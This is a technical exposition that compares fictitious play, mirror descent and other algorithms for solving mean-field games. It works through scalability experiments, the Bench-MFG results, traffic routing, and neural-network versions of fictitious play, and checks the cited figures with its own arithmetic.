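In a finite-horizon game, one can check any proposed solution with the forward and backward equations, whatever the game's structure. A duality identity in Guo and Laurière expresses exploitability as a sum over times, states and actions. Each term is the share of the crowd taking an action multiplied by the reward lost by taking it, so the identity shows where a policy loses reward and how much. In stationary games with crowd-dependent transitions, even this check can be hard because it requires finding the stable distribution, which Yardim and colleagues prove is PPAD-complete.

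## Experiments with a known model: the scalability claims

Convergence theorems provide little information about how the two methods perform on large games. Perolat and colleagues compared them in 2021 using exact computation. They reported solving mean-field games with hundreds of billions of states for the first time, an improvement of four to five orders of magnitude over earlier work. The claim also appears in the conference version, *Scaling Mean Field Games by Online Mirror Descent* (Perolat, Perrin and colleagues, 2022).

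These figures refer to the number of situations in which a player needs an instruction, which is what Perolat and colleagues scaled up. The number of players is infinite in every mean-field game, whether the crowd is choosing between two bars or spread over a million cells. The computer stores the crowd as a list of shares, one for each position.

### The four experiments

In all four experiments, the reward includes the term $-\log\mu(x)$, so a player earns less in a position that holds a larger share of the population.

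The smallest games are Garnets, randomly generated decision problems with 2,000 or 20,000 states and 10 or 20 actions. Each action leads with certainty to one randomly drawn state. Ten states have no reward of their own, and the others have a random reward between 0 and 1. Perolat and colleagues averaged their results over five games of each size.

The second experiment is the evacuation of a 20-storey building. Each floor is a grid of 200 × 200 cells with staircases at two opposite corners, so people must cross the whole floor to reach the next flight down. They start spread evenly over the building and receive a reward of 10 for every time step on the bottom floor. In the computed solution, people head downstairs but spread out around the shortest path.

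In the third experiment, a crowd follows a point of interest on a 1,000 × 1,000 grid whose opposite edges are joined. The point moves towards a randomly chosen corner every 200 steps, five times in total. Everyone sees the same moves, so the game has common noise.

The fourth experiment has several populations that chase one another in a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. Members of each population gain from being near their prey and lose from being near their predators. Perolat and colleagues show an example with four populations that start in different corners. They also vary the terrain, using a plain square, a grid with joined edges, and a square with a large penalised area in the middle.

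### What the state counts contain

Perolat and colleagues count a separate state for each combination of position, time step, history of common noise and population. The building has 200 × 200 × 20 = 800,000 positions, and multiplying by 10,000 time steps gives 8 × 10⁹ states.

In the moving-point game, each stage of 200 steps has 10⁶ × 200 = 2 × 10⁸ combinations of position and time. The first stage has only one possible history, the second has four, the third has 16, and so on. Five random moves create six stages, so the total is

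$$2\times 10^8 \times (1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1024) = 2\times 10^8\times 1365 = 2.73\times 10^{11}.$$

The stated total is correct for five moves, but the formula printed in the 2021 version ends the sum one term early, at $4^4$, which would give only 6.8 × 10¹⁰. Three quarters of the states belong to the last stage, which repeats the same million cells for each of 1,024 histories.

This way of counting is reasonable because a player may need a different instruction in each case. But in the usual notation, where the state $x$ includes neither the time nor the noise history, the building has 800,000 states and the moving-point game has one million. The Garnet counts do leave out time, so they are not directly comparable with the others.

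| Experiment | States | State–action pairs | Memory, mirror descent | Memory, fictitious play | Exploitability shown for both? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garnets | 2 × 10³ to 2 × 10⁴ | 2 × 10⁴ to 4 × 10⁵ | 84–229 KB | 168–458 KB | yes |
| Building | 8 × 10⁹ | 5.6 × 10¹⁰ | 0.21 TB | 0.42 TB | yes |
| Moving point | 2.73 × 10¹¹ | 1.09 × 10¹² | 5 TB | 10 TB | no |
| Chasing, medium | 5 × 10⁷ | 2 × 10⁸ | 0.93 GB | 1.9 GB | yes, for at least one size |
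| Chasing, large | 8 × 10⁸ | 3.2 × 10⁹ | 73 GB | 146 GB | yes, for at least one size |

### Where the factor of two in memory comes from

With $S$ states in this extended sense and $A$ actions, mirror descent stores $SA + S$ numbers for its running totals and one flow. For fictitious play, Perolat and colleagues store two policies and two flows, which take $2SA + 2S$ numbers, twice as many.

For the moving-point game, $SA + S$ is 1.365 × 10¹². At four bytes per number, that is 5.0 TB (counting a terabyte as 2⁴⁰ bytes), which matches the table. The same calculation gives the 0.93 GB listed for the medium chasing game, but it gives only 15 GB for the large one, for which the table lists 73 GB. The 10 TB listed for fictitious play in the largest game can be calculated from the formula without running the algorithm, so it is not evidence that anyone ran fictitious play on that game.

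A version of fictitious play that stores less would remove most of the difference. There is always a best response that uses a single action in each state, so storing it takes one number per state instead of $A$. The program can recover both the average policy and the average flow from one table, which holds the average share of people who are in each state and take each action. The forward sweep only needs to hold the new flow for one time step at a time. Fictitious play then needs $SA + S$ numbers too, so the factor of two comes from the implementation, not the method.

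For either method, memory and computation per round grow in proportion to the size of the table, as long as each action has only a few possible outcomes. Using more time steps or a larger building is therefore practical up to a point. At a billion state–action pairs per second, one sweep through the moving-point game would take about 18 minutes, and each round needs a backward and a forward sweep.

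But the table itself can grow exponentially with the number of random moves or dimensions. A sixth random move of the point would quadruple the number of states to 1.09 × 10¹² and raise mirror descent's memory to about 20 TB. A drone with three position and three velocity coordinates, each divided into 100 values, has 10¹² possible states at every time step, more than the largest game here has in total. An exact method is scalable in that it can handle a very long table, but it doesn't shorten the table, which is one reason to replace the table with a neural network.

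### What the comparison of speeds shows

Perolat and colleagues conclude that mirror descent converges significantly faster than fictitious play. In exact computation, a round takes about as long with either method, so it is fair to compare them by number of rounds. But the evidence is weaker for the larger games.

For the moving-point game, Perolat and colleagues present pictures of the crowd following the point as it shifts to the right, but no exploitability for either method. The pictures show that mirror descent ran at this size and produced sensible behaviour, but not how close the result is to equilibrium, since a crowd can follow a point without anyone following it optimally. They remark that the size makes the game hard for fictitious play, and they report no run of it. They refer to an appendix comparison on a smaller version of the game, but the appendix figures in the paper's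 2021 version cover only the other three experiments. The largest game with published exploitability is therefore the building, which has about one thirty-fourth as many states as the moving-point game.

The learning rates also matter. Perolat and colleagues tried several for each method but give no common rule for choosing the ones they plot. Their version of fictitious play gives the new best response a weight of $\alpha/(2+t)$ in round $t = 0, 1, 2, \dots$, so $\alpha = 1$ is ordinary fictitious play. They also test a damped version with a constant weight $\alpha$. According to the captions, the main plot for the building uses $\alpha = 10^{-5}$ for fictitious play, $10^{-3}$ for the damped version and $10^{-4}$ for mirror descent.

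If the first value is correct, fictitious play barely moves. After $K$ rounds, the best responses together make up a share of the average equal to

$$1 - \prod_{t=0}^{K-1}\Big(1 - \frac{\alpha}{2+t}\Big) \approx \alpha \ln K.$$

For $\alpha = 10^{-5}$, this share is less than 0.01% after 1,000 rounds and only about 0.013% after a million, and the rest is the initial policy. We can therefore learn almost nothing about ordinary fictitious play from such a curve. The damped version would replace about 63% of the initial policy in 1,000 rounds.

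A rate of $10^{-4}$ is not small for mirror descent in this game, because it multiplies Q-values that sum rewards over up to 10,000 steps. If one action earns 1 more than another at every remaining step, its lead in the running totals can grow by about 1 in a single round. The same rate can therefore produce a large step in one method and almost none in the other.

The plot for the chasing game has a similar problem. It uses rates of $10^{-3}$ for fictitious play and $10^{-5}$ for the damped version, so after 1,000 rounds either would have replaced about 1% of the initial policy or less. For this game, an appendix also compares other rates.

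The Garnets provide the best-controlled comparison, because they are small and the results are averages over several random games. With the right learning rate, mirror descent was consistently faster than fictitious play on them, and adding states slowed it down less. It could be unstable with $\alpha = 1$, but it converged quickly with $\alpha = 0.1$. Laurière and colleagues later varied the learning rate and the amount of damping in a game with four connected rooms, and found that values too small or too large worked badly or prevented convergence.

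### How the games favour mirror descent

All the games in the 2021 experiments are strictly monotone and have transitions that do not depend on the crowd, so continuous-time mirror descent provably converges in them. The experiments test whether the discrete algorithm also converges and how well it scales, but not what happens when the assumptions fail. In a 2026 benchmark that includes non-monotone games, Magnino and colleagues found fictitious play surprisingly robust.

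The logarithmic crowd penalty also suits mirror descent particularly well. Suppose that each person chooses one of 100 cells, once, and receives $\bar r(x) - \log p(x)$, where $p(x)$ is the share of people in cell $x$. The equilibrium shares are proportional to $\exp(\bar r(x))$. Since the softmax turns running totals into shares, the logarithm of a share equals its running total up to a constant. One round of mirror descent therefore gives

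$$\log p_{k+1}(x) = (1-\alpha)\log p_k(x) + \alpha\,\bar r(x) + \text{constant}.$$

With $\alpha = 1$, the old shares drop out and the crowd reaches equilibrium in one round. With a smaller $\alpha$, each round multiplies the error by $1-\alpha$.

Fictitious play sends everyone to one cell in each round, so it needs about 100 rounds to send the crowd to every cell once, and many more to get the proportions right. The contrast is less extreme in a building, where people start in different places and a single best response can send them to many cells. But a best response still tends to bunch people together, while a good solution spreads them thinly.

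The logarithm weakens the theory for fictitious play as well. The penalty $-\log\mu(x)$ is the derivative of $\mu(x)(1-\log\mu(x))$, a concave function, so the Garnets and the building are potential games as well as monotone ones. For a class of such games, *Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning* (Geist, Pérolat and colleagues, 2022) used the Frank–Wolfe connection to obtain the first convergence rate for fictitious play in discrete rounds. But the constant $C$ in the usual Frank–Wolfe bound depends on the curvature of the potential, which here grows without limit as $\mu(x)$ approaches zero. The bound may therefore be useless in a large building, where most cells hold a tiny share of the crowd.

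The penalty is still a fair choice, because it is a common model of crowd aversion and Perrin and colleagues had used it to test fictitious play on the beach-bar game. But any lead mirror descent has in these games may not carry over to other kinds of congestion.

### Is the shrinking step to blame?

The usual explanation for fictitious play's slowness is its $1/k$ step. After 1,000 rounds, a new best response changes the average by only a thousandth, and every bad response from the early rounds still counts as much as the latest one. If the shrinking step were the only cause, a constant step should fix the problem.

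The damped version tests this directly. In the building, it too was slower than mirror descent, although Perolat and colleagues' main plot shows it at only one rate. Guo and Laurière provide a cleaner test in their 2026 textbook, again with exact computation and a logarithmic crowd penalty. People in a concert room of 15 × 15 cells move towards two attractions over 20 time steps. Counting time as before, this game has fewer than 5,000 states, so it is useful for comparing the methods but not for testing them at scale. Guo and Laurière ran each method for 1,000 rounds, using the ordinary step for fictitious play.

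The damped version used a constant step of 0.01, which is smaller than the step of fictitious play for the first 99 rounds, and it made slow progress at first. After 100 rounds, its average still contained 37% of the initial flow, compared with about 1% for fictitious play. In later rounds its step was the larger of the two, but exploitability then began to oscillate when people moved exactly as they chose. When people also made random moves half of the time, exploitability kept falling.

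These results fit the example of the two bars, where a constant step kept the crowd oscillating around the equilibrium. In a room where a typical cell holds 1% of the crowd, sending another 1% there roughly doubles the crowding. Random movement probably helps because it spreads each best response over several cells. The shrinking step slows fictitious play but also suppresses these oscillations. Mirror descent can keep a constant step because its policy changes in proportion to the differences in payoff, which get smaller near an equilibrium.

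Other methods also outperform mirror descent in some concert room cases. Guo and Laurière varied the weight of the crowd penalty and compared eight configurations of seven methods. With a weight of 1, however, mirror descent with $\alpha = 0.1$ had the lowest final exploitability, about 0.0077 without random movement and 0.00075 with it. It also ranked first in a small asymmetric maze.

With a weight of 10, the same step size left mirror descent highly exploitable. Reducing $\alpha$ to 0.01 lowered its exploitability to 0.66 without random movement, but fictitious play with a softmax response did better, at 0.53. With random movement, ordinary fictitious play reached 0.17, against 0.48 for mirror descent with the smaller step. So fictitious play is not always the slower method, despite its step of $1/k$. The right step for mirror descent also depends on the strength of the crowd effect, as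 it did for the two bars. If this strength is not known in advance, the step has to be tuned, whereas ordinary fictitious play has nothing to tune.

### Traffic routing

Road traffic is a harder test because congestion lengthens journeys and so affects the transitions. *Solving N-player dynamic routing games with congestion* (Cabannes, Laurière and colleagues, 2021) applies mirror descent to such a model. A driver's state consists of the current road link, the time left on it and the destination. When a driver enters a link, the travel time assigned increases with the share of vehicles already there. At the end of the link, the driver chooses the next one, aiming to arrive as early as possible. The crowd affects the transitions but not the rewards directly, so the convergence proofs for monotone games do not apply.

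Their largest example is the Sioux Falls network, a standard test case in traffic research with 76 links. They model 14,000 vehicles over 100 time steps. The vehicles all depart at the same time, half travelling from one node to another and half in the reverse direction. The game has roughly 1.5 million states, about one five-thousandth as many as the building when counted the same way.

After 100 rounds, a driver could still save an average of 1.55 units of time by switching alone to a better route, which is nearly 6% of a journey of about 27. Cabannes and colleagues acknowledge that the policy is not an equilibrium. Their pictures show some vehicles arriving later than others that made the same journey, whereas at equilibrium all of these would take equally long.

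The run does not show whether mirror descent would eventually converge. Cabannes and colleagues used a step size of 1 for the first 30 rounds, 0.1 for the next 30 and 0.01 for the last 40. The last 40 step sizes add up to 0.4, less than half the size of one step in the first 30 rounds, so the policy had little chance to improve further.

Rounding may also contribute to the remaining gap. The program divides time into fixed steps, so a small change in traffic can make a link's travel time jump. Cabannes and colleagues use two parallel roads to show that a game with such jumps may have no equilibrium. The first road takes 1 unit of time if less than half of the traffic uses it, and 2 otherwise. The second takes 1 unit if at most half of the traffic uses it, and 2 otherwise. One road is always fast and the other slow, and at least half of the drivers are on the slow one, so no algorithm can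 bring exploitability below 0.5.

The 14,000 vehicles in the Sioux Falls example add nothing to the computation. Their number only determines how quickly the roads fill up, so a model with 14 million vehicles and proportionally wider roads would take exactly as long to solve. An algorithm that represents every driver takes longer as drivers are added. On a small road network with 50 vehicles, Guo and Laurière found that 20 rounds took about 0.076 seconds with mirror descent and 120 seconds with counterfactual regret minimisation, a standard method for games with finitely many players. These timings compare equal numbers of rounds, not the time each method needs to reach the same accuracy.

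## Benchmarks across different kinds of game

So far, the comparisons of mirror descent with fictitious play come from games in which players avoid crowds. Magnino and colleagues designed Bench-MFG to test algorithms on games with different structures. All its games are stationary, and the computation is exact except in a small test with learned best responses.

| Structure | Hand-built game |
|---|---|
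| No interaction | walking along seven cells, where higher cells pay more |
| Contractive | staying put or switching places at a prohibitive cost |
| Monotone | a beach with one bar, where crowding lowers the reward |
| Crowd-seeking | a beach with two bars, where crowding raises the reward |
| Potential | four connected rooms with a logarithmic crowd penalty |
| Cyclic | rock-paper-scissors |
| Crowd-dependent transitions | an epidemic, and a grid on which moves into crowded cells often fail |

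Magnino and colleagues test fictitious play, mirror descent, fixed-point iteration with and without damping, and three forms of policy iteration (plain, smoothed and Boltzmann). The smoothed form also averages the population over rounds, and the Boltzmann form chooses actions using a softmax with a fixed temperature.

They also introduce a method that minimises exploitability directly, based on particle swarm optimisation. It keeps 200 candidate policies, each described by a list of scores $\theta_i$ that a softmax turns into probabilities. In every round, each candidate moves as follows:

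$$v_i \leftarrow w v_i + c_1 r_1 (b_i - \theta_i) + c_2 r_2 (b - \theta_i), \qquad \theta_i \leftarrow \theta_i + v_i.$$

Here $b_i$ is the least exploitable position candidate $i$ has visited, $b$ is the least exploitable position any candidate has visited, and $r_1$ and $r_2$ are random numbers between 0 and 1. The method does not rely on monotonicity or a potential, but it must compute a stable population and a best response for every candidate in every round.

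### Random games and the protocol

Hand-built games may happen to suit one method, so Magnino and colleagues also generate games at random. They start from random rewards $R(x,a)$ and transition probabilities with a fixed number of possible next states per action, and then add a random crowd effect. The reward takes one of two forms:

$$r = c\,R(x,a) + \rho\sum_y M_{xy}\,\mu(y) \quad\text{or}\quad r = R(x,a)\Big(c + \rho\sum_y M_{xy}\,\mu(y)\Big),$$

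where the coefficients $M_{xy}$ are random. The crowd changes the transition probabilities in the same two ways, after which the generator sets negative values to zero and rescales the rest. In the additive form the crowd can make new moves possible, while in the multiplicative form it can only strengthen, weaken or block existing ones. Since transitions depend on the crowd, the convergence theorems for monotone games cover neither fictitious play nor mirror descent here.

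Magnino and colleagues generate ten games of each type and report the mean and standard deviation of the final exploitability. On the hand-built games, they run four seeds and use the settings that gave each method the lowest average final exploitability. Choosing settings this way favours methods with more of them to tune. Fictitious play has none, mirror descent has a step size and a temperature, and the particle swarm has four. They do not say how they chose the settings for the random games or how many rounds they ran.

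### Results on the random games

In the column headings, the form of the transitions comes first and that of the rewards second.

| Method | 5 states, additive / multiplicative | 5 states, multiplicative / multiplicative | 25 states, additive / additive | 25 states, multiplicative / additive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-point iteration | 1.65 ± 3.30 | 0.073 ± 0.219 | 0.0010 ± 0.0017 | 0.0002 ± 0.0006 |
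| Damped fixed-point iteration | 1.45 ± 2.85 | 0.040 ± 0.119 | 0.0009 ± 0.0017 | 0.00003 ± 0.0001 |
| Fictitious play | 0.62 ± 1.65 | 0.012 ± 0.024 | 0.0026 ± 0.0036 | 0.0003 ± 0.0007 |
| Policy iteration | 1.87 ± 3.59 | 0.041 ± 0.124 | 0.0030 ± 0.0046 | 0.0027 ± 0.0080 |
| Smoothed policy iteration | 2.32 ± 4.87 | 0.322 ± 0.967 | 0.0010 ± 0.0026 | 0.0003 ± 0.0009 |
| Boltzmann policy iteration | 1.06 ± 1.86 | 0.74 ± 0.85 | 0.95 ± 0.29 | 0.93 ± 0.32 |
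| Mirror descent | 2.31 ± 3.08 | 1.01 ± 0.43 | 1.44 ± 0.39 | 1.47 ± 0.45 |
| Particle swarm | 0.23 ± 0.21 | 0.18 ± 0.24 | 3.86 ± 1.90 | 4.02 ± 2.16 |

On the games with 25 states, mirror descent ends with an exploitability hundreds of times higher than that of fictitious play. Plain fixed-point iteration does slightly better than fictitious play.

The large standard deviations on the 5-state games show how the methods fail. If nine of ten games end at zero and the tenth at $v$, the mean is $v/10$ and the standard deviation is $0.3v$, which is three times the mean. No other ten non-negative numbers give such a high ratio. Fixed-point iteration has exactly this ratio with multiplicative transitions and rewards, so it must have solved nine games almost perfectly and ended the tenth with an exploitability of about 0.73. With additive transitions, its standard deviation is twice the mean, as would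 happen if two games failed equally badly and the other eight were solved. One or two games can therefore decide the ranking in that column, so the gap between 0.62 and 1.65 is weak evidence that fictitious play is better.

Mirror descent left moderate exploitability in all ten 25-state games, whereas fixed-point iteration solved most of them and occasionally failed. The spread of mirror descent's exploitability across the games is less than a third of its mean, which is too small for any game to have ended at zero.

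Fixed-point iteration always returns a deterministic policy, so its success implies that these games have deterministic near-equilibria. The crowd probably also has little influence in them. If people spread over $m$ states, the crowd's effect on a reward is an average of $m$ random coefficients, which typically shrinks like $1/\sqrt m$. Larger random games may therefore be closer to single-player planning problems.

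In their scaling test, Magnino and colleagues increase the number of states to 400, with six actions and five seeds. With multiplicative transitions and additive rewards, fixed-point iteration with and without damping, fictitious play, and "PI variants other than Boltzmann PI" keep their mean exploitability below 0.001. The particle swarm ends at about 5.3 and takes 432 seconds, compared with 274 for fictitious play and 173–181 for the other methods. With additive transitions and multiplicative rewards, the same methods stay below 0.02, the particle swarm ends at about 5.4, and the times are similar.

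It is unclear how mirror descent performed in this test, because Magnino and colleagues do not name it among the successful methods or give a number for it in the text. It could conceivably count as one of the "PI variants", since they describe it elsewhere as similar to Boltzmann policy iteration. But an exploitability below 0.001 would be surprising given its results with 25 states.

The test is also much smaller than the 2021 building benchmark, which has 800,000 positions, partly because the crowd can affect every transition. The generator draws a coefficient for each combination of state, action, next state and crowded state, so a game with 400 states needs 384 million coefficients.

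### Results on the hand-built games

On the hand-built games, Magnino and colleagues find that mirror descent often reaches low exploitability, especially in cyclic games, but is very sensitive to its settings. They also find that fictitious play converges even in non-monotone games, where its convergence isn't guaranteed. Mirror descent did best in the four-rooms game, the particle swarm in the epidemic game, and Boltzmann policy iteration on the congested grid, where all players stand still in the equilibrium the paper shows.

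Mirror descent's success in cyclic games is unexpected, because its discrete steps should move the population away from equilibrium in rock-paper-scissors. A high temperature may explain the result. After the first round, this implementation replaces the random starting policy with a softmax of that policy's Q-values. At a high temperature the softmax is almost uniform, and the uniform policy is the equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors. If the step size is also small, the population then drifts away only slowly. If this explanation is right, good results on rock-paper-scissors would not carry over to cyclic games with a non-uniform equilibrium.

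The particle swarm's performance depends mainly on the number of scores it searches over. The two-bar beach has seven cells and three actions, so a policy consists of 21 scores. With 200 candidates, the swarm reached an exploitability of $7.63\times10^{-6}$ in all four runs. This is $2^{-17}$, so the remainder is probably rounding error. The four rooms require about 500 scores. There, going from 50 to 800 candidates lowered exploitability only from 0.99 to 0.64 on a CPU, while the run time rose from 6 to 67 seconds. On a GPU, 800 candidates left an exploitability of 0.68.

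### The concert room, the maze and the epidemic

Guo and Laurière compare many of the same methods in finite-horizon games, again using exact computation. In the concert room game, where the right step size for mirror descent depended on the crowd penalty, fixed-point iteration oscillates at high exploitability with or without a softmax, and Boltzmann policy iteration also does badly.

The maze is a 7 × 7 grid in which everyone starts in one corner and wants to reach a point near the opposite corner within ten steps. After 1,000 rounds, mirror descent with a step size of 0.1 had an exploitability of about 0.045 when people moved exactly as they chose, and 0.000095 when they also made random moves half the time. It had the lowest exploitability in both cases. Fixed-point iteration again remained highly exploitable.

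In the epidemic game, healthy people choose whether to go out or keep their distance. Their risk of infection when they go out is proportional to the share of people infected, and infected people recover with a fixed probability per step. Guo and Laurière compare fictitious play, mirror descent and the re-centring method of Cui and Koeppl with an approach that turns the equilibrium conditions into an optimisation problem. It adjusts an occupation measure and a value function together to minimise a quantity that is zero exactly at equilibrium. They try several settings for each method and choose the numbers of rounds so that total running times are comparable.

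The optimisation approach worked best with Adam, a gradient method common in training neural networks. This version quickly reduced exploitability to below 1% of its starting value. With 50 time steps, no other method reached that level in the time allowed. With 100 time steps, two other versions of the optimisation approach did, but fictitious play and mirror descent did not. In both this epidemic and the stationary one in Bench-MFG, the most successful method directly minimised a measure of distance from equilibrium.

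### Why the rankings differ

In 2021, Perolat and colleagues found that mirror descent was consistently faster than fictitious play, given a suitable learning rate, but it did far worse in the 2026 experiments on random games. The two sets of experiments differ in game structure, settings, and possibly the number of rounds. Many of the earlier games also had a final time step, while the later ones are stationary.

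Mirror descent did best in the four-room game, which is stationary, so a stationary setting alone does not make it fail. Like the 2021 games, the four-room game has a logarithmic crowd penalty, which suits mirror descent particularly well.

The structure of the game affects how well mirror descent's competitors perform. Fixed-point iteration solved nearly all the 25-state random games but oscillated in the concert room. The difference must come from the games, because the method has no step size and running more rounds does not stop an oscillation. The concert room's logarithmic penalty forces people to spread out, so a method that sends everyone in the same state the same way fails there. The random games have near-equilibria without randomisation, which such a method can reach in a few rounds.

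This does not explain why mirror descent itself ends at 1.4. Lack of monotonicity or slow progress could be responsible. In the contractive version of the two-bar game, which fixed-point iteration solves in one round, mirror descent with $\alpha = 0.01$ still has an exploitability of 0.2 after 100 rounds, starting from an even split. With $\alpha = 1$, its exploitability is below 0.01 after three rounds.

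A rough calculation shows what slow progress would mean in the random games. Suppose the crowd had no influence at all. In continuous time, mirror descent's policy would then improve steadily, and the earlier regret bound would limit its exploitability at learning time $t$ to

$$\frac{\log|A|}{(1-\gamma)\,t}.$$

With ten actions and a discount factor of 0.9, exploitability can be 1.44 only up to $t \approx 16$, or 1,600 rounds with a step size of 0.01 and a temperature of 1. A run that ended earlier could produce the reported result even in a game without interaction.

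The published results cannot distinguish the effect of the number of rounds from that of the step size, because doubling either has nearly the same effect when steps are small. They also cannot rule out that the crowd effect keeps mirror descent from converging. Longer runs with several step sizes would help distinguish these explanations. If exploitability then fell to near zero, the original runs were too short or their steps too small. The only clean evidence about step size comes from the concert room, where Guo and Laurière ran mirror descent with two step sizes and changed nothing else.

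Public code makes such reruns possible. Magnino and colleagues have released their benchmark, and Guo and Laurière have released the code and data for their crowd experiments, which use OpenSpiel. Their epidemic experiments use MFGLib, a library that separates the description of a game from the algorithm that solves it. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) explain in *MFGLib* that researchers otherwise have to rewrite the algorithms for each publication, which takes time and can introduce errors. Algorithms in a shared library still need tuning. MFGLib's default step size for mirror descent is 1, ten times the value that already failed in the concert room with a strong crowd penalty. The library includes automatic tuning for all its algorithms (*MFGLib*, 2023).

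### Equally good solutions that differ

Two methods can both reach low exploitability but find different equilibria, as mirror descent and the particle swarm did on the beach with two bars, where people like crowds. Magnino and colleagues state that when people seek crowds strongly enough, there are exactly two equilibria, each with everyone at one bar. But there must also be a symmetric equilibrium. Swapping left and right leaves the game unchanged, so a player facing a symmetric crowd always has a symmetric best response, and the usual existence proof also works if we allow only symmetric policies.

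Guo and Laurière measure how much the starting point affects where their optimisation approach ends. In their game, players move between five states over ten time steps. The game has at least three equilibria, in which everyone gathers in state 1, 2 or 3. They start the approach at random points within a distance $\delta$ of one of these equilibria and report the percentage of runs that end closest to that equilibrium, with 20 runs per percentage.

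| Distance $\delta$ | Started near 1, ended near 1 | Started near 2, ended near 2 | Started near 3, ended near 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 70% | 75% | 65% |
| 0.2 | 50% | 65% | 60% |
| 0.8 | 45% | 40% | 30% |
| 1.0 | 40% | 45% | 25% |

Nearly all runs found some equilibrium, since at most one in 20 in any group failed to reduce exploitability to a thousandth of its starting value. At the largest distance, the average of 37% is close to the one third expected by chance, so the starting point no longer seems to matter. Even at the smallest distance, about 30% of runs missed the nearby equilibrium. Guo and Laurière prove that ordinary projected gradient descent stays near an equilibrium if it starts close enough, but these runs used a faster variant of Adam, which the theorem does not cover.

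Exploitability does not show which equilibrium a method has found, so Magnino and colleagues recommend also showing the population and the policy. In the examples here, which equilibrium the method finds makes little difference to the players, because the two bars are mirror images and states 1, 2 and 3 give the same reward. If one bar were better, the whole crowd could still gather at the worse one, and exploitability would be zero.

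## Fictitious play with neural networks

Almost all the comparisons so far use tables. In a game with continuous positions, or with too many states for a table, each best response is a neural network, and fictitious play has to average these networks. In *Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Mean Field Games*, Laurière, Perrin and colleagues (2022) write that the difficulty of averaging them is one of the things that limits the use of deep reinforcement learning in larger mean-field games.

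The obvious shortcut is to average the networks' weights, the numbers that training adjusts. It fails because a network's output is not linear in its weights. Consider a tiny network that takes a position $x$ and returns a score for moving right:

$$f(x) = v_1\max(0, w_1x) + v_2\max(0, w_2x).$$

With $w_1 = v_1 = 1$ and $w_2 = v_2 = -1$, the network computes $f(x) = x$. With $w_1 = v_1 = -1$ and $w_2 = v_2 = 1$, the two terms swap places and it computes the same function. But averaging the two sets of weights makes every weight zero, so the averaged network returns 0 whatever the player's position, even though the two original policies are identical.

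Averaging the outputs also gives the wrong probabilities if the outputs are softmax scores. If one policy turns left with probability 0.999 and another with probability 0.5, the average probability is 0.75, but averaging the scores gives a probability of 0.97. Averaging the probabilities would still require the visit weights from the station example, which a policy network does not contain.

### Keeping every past policy

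*Mean Field Games Flock! The Reinforcement Learning Way* (Perrin, Laurière et al., 2021) avoids the problem by keeping every best response, so that each player can draw one at random before the game. If players drew a new one at every step, they would play the unweighted average, which would produce a different flow.

Their game models a flock of birds. A bird's state is its position $x$ and velocity $v$, and its action is an acceleration. The reward includes the term

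$$-\Big\|\int \frac{v - v'}{(1+\|x-x'\|^2)^{\beta}}\,d\mu(x',v')\Big\|^2,$$

which penalises a bird for flying differently from the others. If $\beta = 0$, all other birds count equally, and with a larger $\beta$ the nearest ones count most. Because the reward encourages birds to behave alike, the convergence theorems for monotone games do not apply. In three-dimensional space the state has six coordinates, too many for a table of useful resolution.

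In each round, Perrin and colleagues train a best response with soft actor-critic, a method that learns a policy network and a Q-network together and adds a reward bonus for random actions. They then train a normalising flow, a network that turns random noise into samples from a chosen distribution, to reproduce the crowd that the new policy generates. Averaging the weights of these flows would fail too, so after $j$ rounds they draw each bird from the average crowd by picking one of the $j$ stored flows uniformly at random and sampling from it. They train another flow on these samples and use it as the crowd for the next best response.

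Memory therefore grows by one policy and one flow per round. A policy network with two hidden layers of 256 units has about 68,000 weights, or 0.27 MB, so a thousand of them take 270 MB. That is manageable, but Laurière and colleagues note that harder games are likely to need more rounds and larger networks. The method also never produces a single network that plays the average policy.

In a four-dimensional test, the reward drew the birds towards two parallel lines. With $\beta = 100$, birds on different lines had practically no influence on each other, and the birds formed two groups that flew in opposite directions. With $\beta = 0$, all the birds flew the same way. In six dimensions, the birds learned to fly between columns, and different random seeds led to different routes. A simpler test had at least four equilibrium velocities, and biasing the birds' initial velocities determined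 which one the algorithm found.

### Training one network to imitate the past

Laurière and colleagues replace the collection with a single network that learns the average policy from examples. Their method, deep average-network fictitious play, adapts an idea that Johannes Heinrich and David Silver had developed for poker. It covers games with finitely many actions and repeats four steps:

1. Compute the population flow that the average network generates.
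2. Train a best response to this flow with deep Q-learning.
3. Run the best response and add a fixed number of its (time, state, action) triples to a buffer.
4. Train the average network $\bar\pi_\theta$ on the whole buffer $\mathcal{B}$ by minimising

$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(n,x,a)\sim\mathcal{B}}\big[\log \bar\pi_{\theta,n}(a|x)\big].$$

The loss is small when the network gives high probability to the actions in the buffer. For a given time and state, it is smallest when the probability of each action equals that action's relative frequency among the buffer's entries for that time and state.

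These frequencies already include the right weights. The best response of round $i$ adds an entry for a state only when it visits that state, so it contributes the triple $(n,x,a)$ in proportion to $\mu^i_n(x)\,\pi^i_n(a|x)$. The frequency of action $a$ is therefore the visit-weighted average that fictitious play needs. In the station example, 100 people from each round add 90 left turns and 10 right turns to the buffer, and the network learns to turn left with probability 0.9 without a separate calculation of how crowded the hall was.

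The argument requires every round to add the same number of triples. The best response must also act without the random exploratory moves that Q-learning uses during training, or the network would learn to imitate those too. In states with few entries, the network has to generalize from similar states, but any errors there affect few people.

Guo and Laurière's warning about crowd-dependent transitions also applies here. The algorithm recomputes the flow from the network in every round, so the policy and the flow always match, but the flow may no longer be the average of past flows. Imitation errors have a similar effect because they change the crowd that the next best response faces.

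The buffer also grows with every round, but each entry is only a few numbers, and one can delete the whole buffer after training. A fixed-size buffer would work too if reservoir sampling kept it a random sample of all rounds. Once the buffer holds $M$ triples, the $m$-th triple enters with probability $M/m$ and replaces a random entry. Deleting the oldest entries instead would remove the early rounds from the training data, and the network would no longer learn the average in the theorems.

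Laurière and colleagues tested the method on five games, and a neural form of mirror descent converged faster in all of them. They computed the population flow and the exploitability exactly from the known model. The tests therefore include errors from learning the best response and from imitation, but not from estimating the population.

### Why continuous positions call for a density

The population is hard to represent in a continuous space. *Solving Continuous Mean Field Games* (Magnino, Shao and colleagues, NeurIPS, 2025) addresses this with DEDA-FP (Density-Enhanced Deep-Average Fictitious Play). The method handles continuous states and actions in games with a final time step, where the population changes over time.

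The difficulty depends on how players affect one another. If the reward depends on the players' average position, a few hundred simulated players give a good estimate. But a congestion penalty such as $-\mu(x)$ or $-\log\mu(x)$ depends on the population density at a single point, which can't be estimated by counting the simulated players there because the chance that any of them is at exactly that point is zero.

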